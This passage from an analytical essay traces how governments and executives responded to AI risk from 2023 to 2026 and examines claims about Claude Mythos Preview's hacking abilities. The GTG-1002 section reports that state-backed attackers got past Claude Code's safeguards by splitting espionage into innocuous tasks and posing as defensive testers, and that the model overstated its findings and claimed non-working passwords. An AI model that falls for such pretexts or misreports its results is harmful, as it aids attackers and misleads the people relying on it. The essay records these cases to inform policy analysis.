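| Republicans who agree | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who agree | 75% | 84% |
| Expect AI's overall effect to 2100 to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Expect AI's overall effect to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |

The rise in support for regulation was large and remained statistically significant after Hatz and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Republicans went from minority to majority support. They appear to have moved more than Democrats, but the difference between the parties wasn't statistically significant and could be chance.

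Support for particular policies showed no significant change. Across both rounds, 80 per cent of officials favoured stricter data privacy rules and 72 per cent favoured regulation to make deployed AI safe, robust and fair, while 58 per cent opposed a universal basic income. One reading is that officials had become convinced that something should be done about AI but had not changed their minds about what. However, smaller changes were hard to detect because each official answered only five of the fifteen policy questions, leaving roughly 170 answers per policy per year. Among Democrats, support for the rule on safe deployment could plausibly have changed by anything from a slight fall to a rise about as big as the rise in their support for regulation in general.

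The finding on expected harms also depends on how "I don't know" answers are treated. In their main analysis, Hatz and colleagues counted them as neutral and found no significant change in any expected effect for 2025–2050. In a second analysis, they estimated what the undecided might have answered. Expectations for jobs, quality of life, the economy and American democracy then became significantly worse, and more officials expected misinformation to increase. The second analysis and the much gloomier answers about 2100 suggest that officials did become more worried, though the evidence is weaker than it is for regulation.

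CivicPulse drew a fresh sample for the second round, so the survey can't show that any individual changed their mind. It also had no comparison group of officials who had missed the news about AI. The second round coincided with the year's heaviest publicity about AI, when the one-sentence statement on extinction risk appeared and company heads were visiting governments. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the press could each have produced the result. Hatz and colleagues say that they can't exclude other influences, and that the findings may not hold for state or federal politicians. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk, funded them, but both rounds used identical wording, which limits how much the funding could have affected the trend.

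More than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Since 57 per cent thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years, they mostly expected others to write the regulation they endorsed.

### The Yale poll of chief executives

In June 2023, Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute polled 119 chief executives at a virtual summit, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, and gave the results to CNN. Egan reported that 34 per cent said AI could destroy humanity in ten years and 8 per cent said it could do so in five. The other 58 per cent said it could never happen and that they were "not worried". Headlines added the first two figures together to get the widely quoted 42 per cent, which represents about 50 people.

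"Could potentially" can describe a one per cent chance or a fifty per cent chance. Judging by the reported options, chief executives also had no way to answer that the danger was real but thirty years away, or that it was extremely unlikely.

In answer to a separate question, 58 per cent said that people weren't overstating the potential catastrophe. If the same executives answered both questions, at least 16 per cent of them said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that talk of catastrophe wasn't overstated. They must have had a smaller catastrophe in mind or answered without much thought.

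The summit was invitation-only (Fortune, 2023), so the 119 respondents don't represent chief executives in general. There was no earlier round of the poll, so it can't show that anyone's opinion had changed. Respondents also gave up nothing by answering as they did. In the same poll, 87 per cent said that the opportunity from AI wasn't overstated, and Gizmodo's *42% of CEOs Think AI Will Destroy Humanity* observed that chief executives were replacing workers with AI at the time.

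Both surveys record opinions from the spring and early summer of 2023 about systems much weaker than those of 2026, so they do not show what officials or executives think today.

### What was binding

Most of what the two governments announced in 2023 depended on voluntary cooperation. There was no penalty for breaking the July commitments. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the agreement on testing models before release was legally binding. Britain's AI Safety Institute had staff and a budget, but no legal power to make companies provide their models.

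Biden's order was binding. It gave federal agencies between 90 and 365 days to complete their tasks, and it required companies training models above a set amount of computing power to report the results of their safety tests. Probably no model then on sale reached that threshold, and companies did not have to pass the tests. A later president could also revoke the order, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

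Congress passed no comprehensive AI legislation in 2023, but American states enacted 14 AI-related laws, by the count that Hatz and colleagues cite, most of them on narrow subjects such as political deepfakes or police use of AI. China's rules for public chatbots took effect that August. The European Union was finishing its AI Act, which the European Commission had first proposed in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's public release.

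## The turn away from safety, 2024 to early 2026

By the summer of 2025, little remained of what the federal government had set up in 2023. President Trump had revoked Biden's order, and his administration had dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, founded around the time of the Bletchley summit. AI systems had become much more capable over the same period, so if capability alone moved leaders, their concern should have grown.

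### Longer tasks and looser rules

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a running record of the improvement, kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to have a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR estimates it by running the model on about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fitting a curve to the results.

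| Period | A leading model and its time horizon | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o, about 6 minutes | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 (September) |
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1 hour | Trump revoked Biden's order (January); Vice President JD Vance spoke in Paris (February) |
| Spring 2025 | o3, 2 hours | The Commerce Department announced a new name for the AI Safety Institute (June) |
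| Summer 2025 | GPT-5, 3 hours 34 minutes | The White House published its AI Action Plan (July) |
| Autumn 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 hours 20 minutes | David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (November) |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours | Federal officials were still resisting state AI laws |

All the figures except the last come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated older models in January, in most cases on a larger set of tasks. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. The twelve hours for Opus 4.6 is the corrected figure.

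The estimate for Opus 4.6 is still rough. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), it drops to 7 hours 11 minutes if only the tasks METR has kept private are counted, and fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35 per cent. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors complained that many readers overstate its precision. But even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 were six hours, models would have improved sixfold in a year.

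Time horizon doesn't measure danger, though. METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and a model that can debug software for half a day may or may not be able to help someone attack a power station. Leaders also couldn't have been ignoring this measure in early 2025, because METR first published it in March, a month after Vance's speech. The comparison therefore tests whether capability moves leaders when nobody has shown it to them, and provides little evidence about what a good demonstration could do.

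### A veto by a governor who accepted the risk

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. According to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024), the bill covered the largest and most expensive models and aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction. Developers would have had to give the state attorney general their safety plans and be able to switch off models under their control. The attorney general could also have held them liable if those models caused harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

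Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, although he agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*) and disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. He objected to the bill's use of cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. A small specialised model could escape the rules despite being just as dangerous as a large one, while a large model would face strict standards even for trivial uses. He thought this might make the public feel safer than it was. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

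Size was a reasonable place to start because new capabilities were appearing first in the largest models, though it is a crude measure of danger. Newsom's demand for evidence was also awkward, because the bill would have made developers plan and run some tests, and a state that won't wait for a catastrophe has to get most of its evidence from tests.

A governor had other reasons to veto the bill. Newsom began the argument in his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill. The industry wasn't united, since Anthropic had said after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

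Newsom's next steps suggest that he meant what he wrote about the risk. He asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The new law was milder, without the liability that companies had fought hardest. Newsom seems to have been about as concerned about the risk when he signed it as when he vetoed the earlier bill.

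### New people in Washington, with old opinions

In Washington, the turn away from safety came with a new administration. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report safety tests. Three days later he signed his own order, which, according to Klare (2026) in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, told officials to end the measures Biden's administration had taken to regulate advanced models.

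The turn away from safety did not require anyone to change their mind. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had told Fox Business that February that AI was maybe the most dangerous thing out there, and he mentioned a fake of himself promoting somebody's product. Fakes of Biden had apparently alarmed him too, but his party wanted rules on AI and Trump's did not.

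Vance, too, held his views before he became vice president. As a senator in July 2024, he told a hearing that he worried when the heads of large technology companies warned of AI's dangers and asked Congress to regulate quickly, because the rules might favour those companies.

Vance took this view to Paris in February 2025, to the third summit in the series Sunak had started. He said he would talk about "AI opportunity" rather than safety, the theme of the first summit (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). People remembered his line that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Towards the end he added that this didn't mean all safety concerns "go out the window". Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the speech as a much-needed shift.

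More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) reports that a spokesman for Keir Starmer, who had replaced Sunak as prime minister, thought the text too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. Britain's refusal to sign was therefore not a rejection of safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same week.

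On 3 June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. His statement was mostly rhetoric, because the old institute had no power to limit anybody.

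CAISI's work changed less than its name. It stayed inside the same government agency and remained the industry's main contact for testing, according to NIST (2025). Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and to look into foreign influence through rivals' AI, according to a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, which welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The institute outlasted the alarm during which it was founded, as Downs had predicted such bodies would.

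### DeepSeek and the race with China

On the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download for free. In DeepSeek's own tests, it came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, partly because investors believed DeepSeek had trained its models very cheaply. Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

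R1 strengthened an argument that had been around for years: if the United States slows its own companies while China is only a few months behind, Chinese companies will build the same systems anyway. The world would then face the same dangers, with less American influence over them and possibly with an authoritarian government in the lead. Vance made this argument in May 2025, when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government would pause AI development if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. He was already familiar with the concern, having read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control.

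But DeepSeek can't have caused the turn. The revocation came on the day R1 was released and had been party policy for six months. Trump signed his replacement order four days before the market fell. The release may have made Vance's tone in Paris sharper, though he never named the company there. The Action Plan of July 2025 is also consistent with some influence from DeepSeek. Klare quotes it as saying that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and had to dismantle unnecessary regulation. DeepSeek's success made the US government want to move faster, as AlphaGo's had done in Beijing.

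The race argument should favour keeping the best chips away from China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for doing so in the week after the market fell. But Sacks vocally supported loosening controls on chip exports, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* notes. He argued that selling American chips keeps other countries dependent on American technology. That is a possible strategy, but it suggests that commercial interests mattered alongside fear of Beijing.

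Leaders also concluded more from this argument than it supports. A few weeks of testing before release would hardly decide a race, and Biden's order hadn't required any model to pass the tests.

### Growth, and companies that ask for rules

Vance compared AI to the steam engine and said that too much regulation would prevent a new industrial revolution. The best argument for this is that delay also harms people. If a rule holds up a useful medical tool by two years, people the tool would have saved will die, and newspapers won't report who they were. Politicians may therefore be too cautious about new technology, because they get blamed only for harm that people can see.

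Growth had also become more urgent for European leaders. At the summit Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, defended the EU's AI Act but promised to cut red tape, and she announced that an investment programme had reached €200 billion. Emmanuel Macron said, "We're in the race." Neither had given up on safety rules, and treating growth as more urgent doesn't imply that they thought the danger was any smaller.

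Vance also argued that leaders should be suspicious when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation. He cited the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which he said buried small firms in legal costs. The suspicion had a basis, since Altman had asked the Senate to require AI licences in 2023.

If large AI companies had wanted safety rules as a barrier against competitors, most had stopped asking for them by 2025. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, the strongest safety bill any American legislature had passed, and Altman dismissed the need for further restrictions in Europe while visiting Paris. The best-known exception was Amodei, who called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". The companies may still have preferred weak rules they could write themselves to strong rules written by others.

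### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks, a venture capitalist before he joined the White House, went further than Vance. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". In November he argued that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traced more than $1 billion of funding to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. The largest by far was Open Philanthropy, the organisation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

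A handful of donors did pay for think tanks, researchers and campaigners who briefed governments. When several of these groups give a minister the same warning, she may think she has heard several independent opinions. In Vinsel's criti-hype theory, companies talk up the danger to sell products. Sacks added philanthropists who talk it up because they sincerely believe it. His explanation is harder to dismiss because they have spent a great deal of their own money.

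He was less convincing about the public. His main evidence was polling in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents but only 39 per cent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways, from economic growth to control of the press, that the gap can't be attributed to grants. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers the donors talk about. He also pointed out that a risk is no less serious because wealthy people agree that it is serious. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognised.

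### The disaster that had not come

The 2023 pause letter asked for a halt to training AI models more powerful than GPT-4. Companies then released several such models and no catastrophe followed, though many people had expected something dramatic. Officials who had heard warnings of extinction could reasonably question those warnings.

Sacks took advantage of this in August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a disappointed public. He wrote that believers in doom had predicted one model would start improving itself and leave all the others behind. Instead, he argued, several companies had models of similar quality and were competing hard, so no single firm was about to control the world. This was a good point against that particular forecast, and the absence of a sudden leap was informative for leaders who had been told to expect one.

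GPT-5 was weaker evidence that progress had slowed. In METR's January table, its time horizon was almost twice that of o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. People who chatted with GPT-5 probably noticed little difference, because most of the gain was in long technical tasks that they never gave it. The 2023 statement on extinction risk had also set no date, so it is hard to refute and hard to use as a reason for acting this year.

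### GTG-1002

On 13 November 2025, days after Sacks's post, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. They split the work into tasks that looked harmless and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions per target.

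This incident had real victims, but almost everything the public knew about it came from Anthropic. The company named no victims and published none of the technical traces that other defenders would need to check its account. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont and Dan Tentler, doubted that the attackers had achieved anything new, or that a model that often frustrates ordinary users had worked so well for them. Anthropic's own report partly supported the sceptics. It said that Claude had exaggerated its findings and claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and that the group had relied mainly on standard hacking tools.

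The claim of 80 to 90 per cent was therefore hype by the definition used here, whether or not it was accurate. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, which its report recommended. But Anthropic was admitting that criminals had fooled its product, which would not help it sell to banks, and a company inventing a success for its model would probably have left out the made-up passwords.

Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, wrote within a day that AI would "destroy us" unless Congress made regulation a priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being played by people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence. The Republican chairman of the House homeland security committee, Andrew Garbarino, asked Amodei to testify, and another Anthropic official appeared at a hearing on 17 December.

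No federal rule on AI developers followed. Less than a month after the disclosure, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The incident caused no visible damage, and the only account of it came from a party with a stake in the matter, so officials could interpret it to fit their existing views. Murphy saw it as a reason to regulate AI, while anyone who already thought in terms of a race could take the involvement of Chinese spies as a reason to stay ahead of China.

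### Signs of a turn before April 2026

Congress didn't always follow the White House on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. The vote is weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, because many senators were defending children's safety, musicians' rights or their own states' powers. In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers to submit advanced models for federal testing, but their bill didn't pass.

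In February 2026 Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told the New York Times, in a remark Klare quotes, that politics had shifted in his favour, "mostly because the capabilities are increasing". This is the clearest claim from before Mythos that capability was starting to move politicians, but campaigners tend to say they are winning. Platformer observed that voters' anger about data centres was also setting the administration against some of its supporters. That would have made politicians more critical of AI companies even if the models had not improved.

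As late as that spring, Trump officials were pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency, so the bills probably had some chance of passing.

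## Claude Mythos Preview: what was shown, who checked it and who called it hype

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said was too good at breaking into software to sell to the public.

Much of the argument that followed comes from confusing the ability to find vulnerabilities with the ability to write exploits. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the working tool that uses it. Many models can find vulnerabilities, but far fewer can turn them into exploits.

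### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave three examples, all already patched. OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. FFmpeg, which handles video for many programs, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. In Linux, Mythos combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

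Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), security researchers at Anthropic, gave more detail the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They compared Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of Firefox flaws that had already been fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning. The researchers had not trained the model to do this, and they thought the skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. They also acknowledged that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit.

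Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release and gave it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. This scheme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair their systems before similar models became common. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and promised a public report within 90 days. On 2 June it extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

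The announcement also suited people whose main concern was China. Anthropic wrote that such capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

### What outsiders could check on the day

Outsiders could check very little because more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities had no patch yet, and Anthropic couldn't describe them without helping attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. Instead of details, they published hashes, which are digital fingerprints of documents they were keeping secret. A hash lets a company prove later that it already had a document in April, but it doesn't show that the flaw described in the document is real or serious.

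Anthropic had also paid security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and in 89 per cent of cases they gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model. That is encouraging, but 198 is a small part of the "thousands" claimed, and the contractors worked for Anthropic. The claim of thousands was therefore hype on 7 April by the definition used here, although Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the evidence.

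Governments may have known more than the public did. Anthropic said it had been discussing the model with American officials, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) later said it had tested the model before deployment.

### The British network test

AISI published the main outside check, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, later in April. It tested Mythos on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best, completed 16.

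Three successes in ten attempts could reflect a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The average number of steps is a better measure of the gap between the models because it uses the failed attempts too.

AISI also set Mythos separate puzzles, each testing one hacking skill. It solved 73 per cent of the expert-level ones, which no model could solve before April 2025. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored about as well on easier puzzles. Mythos stood out mainly when it had to keep a long attack going.

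The simulated network was an easy target because nobody was defending it, it lacked security tools that real companies often have, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also gave Mythos initial access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had got it inside, but AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported this as a finding that Mythos "can’t reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". That overstates the model's limits, since AISI hadn't tested it on any hardened networks.

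Mythos failed on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence of whether it could attack a power plant.

By May AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The first version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, the newer version's improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. Its success on Cooling Tower is harder to dismiss because no model had finished it before.

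AISI's results can't show whether Mythos finds unknown flaws in software that millions of people use, which was Anthropic's headline claim, because AISI's experts built the test networks and put the weaknesses there themselves. The people who maintain that software were the ones who could judge the claim.

### Firefox and curl

Mozilla announced on 21 April that Mythos had helped it find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, all fixed in that week's release. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) described this as important data in a debate about whether Anthropic was just building hype. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes, according to the Mozilla statement reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

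Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Firefox releases in April contained 423 security fixes from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month in 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla had no reason to have its staff work long days for weeks if the bugs weren't real.

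But the jump from 22 to 271 reflects more than a change of model. In between, Mozilla built its own system for directing the models, reproducing each bug and removing duplicates, and it gives that system a good part of the credit. A bug can also get a high rating without anyone having a working attack, because Mozilla assumes that certain kinds of crash could be exploitable and doesn't usually check. An attacker would normally need to combine several flaws to take over the browser. Mozilla also said, in a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, that it had seen no bug an elite human researcher couldn't have found, though The Next Web thought no human team could have matched the speed.

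The developers of curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, had a very different experience. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, wrote in May on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that someone with access to Mythos had scanned curl for him and sent a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team judged that one was a real vulnerability, of low severity, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any mistakes. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the fuss about Mythos was "primarily marketing".

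He cautioned that this was only one project and that earlier tools had already found the easy bugs, leaving the fewest for the last tool to run. Because curl is also among the most thoroughly examined programs in the world, the short list may reflect the quality of its code more than any weakness in Mythos. Still, if Mythos were far better than the other tools, one would expect it to find at least one serious bug they had missed, and in curl it didn't.

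A later scan had a similar result. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that Anthropic's scanning service sent him 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November. His team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. He doesn't know which model the service uses, so the scan may not have used Mythos.

### Ten thousand flaws, and how many anyone examined

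The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic released most of these partner figures, and outsiders can't inspect the underlying flaws.

The figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, are more useful. Mythos had rated 6,202 flaws there as high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of them and found that 90.6 per cent were real, but only 62.4 per cent (1,094) deserved that rating. The 62.4 per cent figure looks worse than the 89 per cent agreement in April, although the two samples may not be comparable.

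Of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers by then, 75 had a patch. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. This slow pace of repair supports Anthropic's warning better than the big totals do. If defenders with early access and outside help take this long to repair flaws, an attacker with a similar model would have plenty of time to exploit them.

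### Was the alarm a sales pitch?

Anthropic gained from the alarm, as Vinsel's theory of criti-hype would predict. People around the world heard that it had built a formidable model, and its Glasswing partners were big companies that would pay for the model once their free credits ran out. Stenberg called the launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt", and the security expert Bruce Schneier dismissed it in similar terms.

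Anthropic's decision to withhold the model doesn't refute the critics. The company gave up some sales, but it said from the start that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. On 6 October it opened a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualify under a three-level access scheme, so withholding the model mainly delayed income. Letting AISI test the model and publish the failures along with the successes is better evidence of good faith.

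The critics also had interests at stake. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, by a writer with a background in penetration testing, notes that Schneier relied mainly on research by AISLE, a company that sells an AI system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities, and that he advises AISLE. Schneier himself called the Firefox total "an extraordinary number" on his blog. Because both sides had motives, it makes sense to look for outside tests, and there were several by late May.

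### Could cheaper models have done it?

Sceptics' most cited objection came from AISLE's research. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the chunks of text that models process), found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased. One model also worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw in full. Fort argued that the system around a model matters more than the model. He compared this to a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere, who will find more than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look.

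The testers had already told the models which part of the code to search, and finding a few faulty lines among hundreds of thousands is much of the work. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* adds that the OpenBSD question hinted at the kind of mistake to look for. The essay also describes an experiment by Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools. Semgrep gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the right files but no hint, and none of them found either flaw.

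After a reader raised the problem of false alarms, Fort showed six models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each, and published the results. Only one model recognised every time that the code was now safe. A tool that flags safe code would overwhelm maintainers with false reports unless something else filtered them. Fort takes this as further support for his view that the system is what matters.

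He may be right about finding flaws. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* mentions that Vidoc Security also attempted a replication, using GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, and notes that neither group disputed Mythos's overall performance. Fort later claimed in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that his company's system matched Mythos at finding unknown flaws with widely available models, and that the maintainers had confirmed each flaw.

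Anthropic held Mythos back mainly because it could turn flaws into complete attacks, not just find them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability concerned them most. AISLE had asked the small models only to reason about exploits, not to build them. On ExploitBench, an academic test of building exploits, Mythos took full control in 16 to 18 of 41 cases and GPT-5.5 in one or two, according to the essay on overstated capabilities. Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench, so the test isn't entirely independent. The security company XBOW found Mythos substantially better than earlier models at spotting possible flaws in source code, but thought the much cheaper GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most purposes.

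### A "special model"?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI, pointed out that Mythos was close to the existing trend on a general index of AI capability. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought that AI as a whole had leapt forward in April, but a weaker reply to Anthropic's claims about hacking, because a general index combines many skills and can hide a jump in one.

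In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that AI models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos was well above that trend, but AISI couldn't measure how far above because the model solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 was also well above the trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of faster progress.

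Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said Mythos was not a "special model". GPT-5.5, which arrived within weeks, supported his claim, at least for attacks on undefended networks. Models that anyone can download were further behind. AISI found DeepSeek's V4-Pro comparable on cyber tasks to Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier, but warned that the result couldn't be used to predict when downloadable models would match Mythos.

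Sceptics argued that Mythos might have been harmless, since a rival model, GPT-5.5, had gone on public sale without causing a disaster. The ExploitBench results weaken that argument, because GPT-5.5 was far worse at the skill that worried Anthropic. And if Mythos wasn't special, its risks are harder to contain, since one company's restraint can't stop others from selling something similar. Leaders probably had more reason to worry about the trend in AI capabilities than about Mythos in particular.

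### What was known, and when

The amount of evidence officials had when they met bank chiefs or prepared an executive order depended on the date. Anyone who acted in the first days after 7 April had the evidence in the second column below, plus whatever they had learned in private.

| Claim | Public evidence on 7 April | Evidence since | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos finds unknown flaws in heavily tested software | A few patched examples | 271 flaws fixed in Firefox (21 April) | Confirmed |
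| It can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network, once inside | None | 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's test (April), 6 of 10 for a newer version (May) | Confirmed |
| It has found thousands of serious flaws | 198 reports checked by Anthropic's contractors | 1,094 confirmed as serious in open-source software (22 May) | Partly confirmed |
| It is far ahead of other models | Anthropic's own comparisons | Clear lead in building exploits; GPT-5.5 level with the first version on The Last Ones (May) | Partly confirmed |
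| Similar models will soon spread | A forecast | GPT-5.5 (by May); no evidence yet of a downloadable equivalent | Partly confirmed |
| It found flaws in every major operating system and browser | Named examples for only some of them | Detailed confirmation for Firefox; no comparable outside check of the full list | Unverified |
| It could break into well-defended networks, a fear that went beyond Anthropic's published tests | None | AISI still had no results against active defences (May) | Unverified |

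## Finance officials and the White House after Mythos

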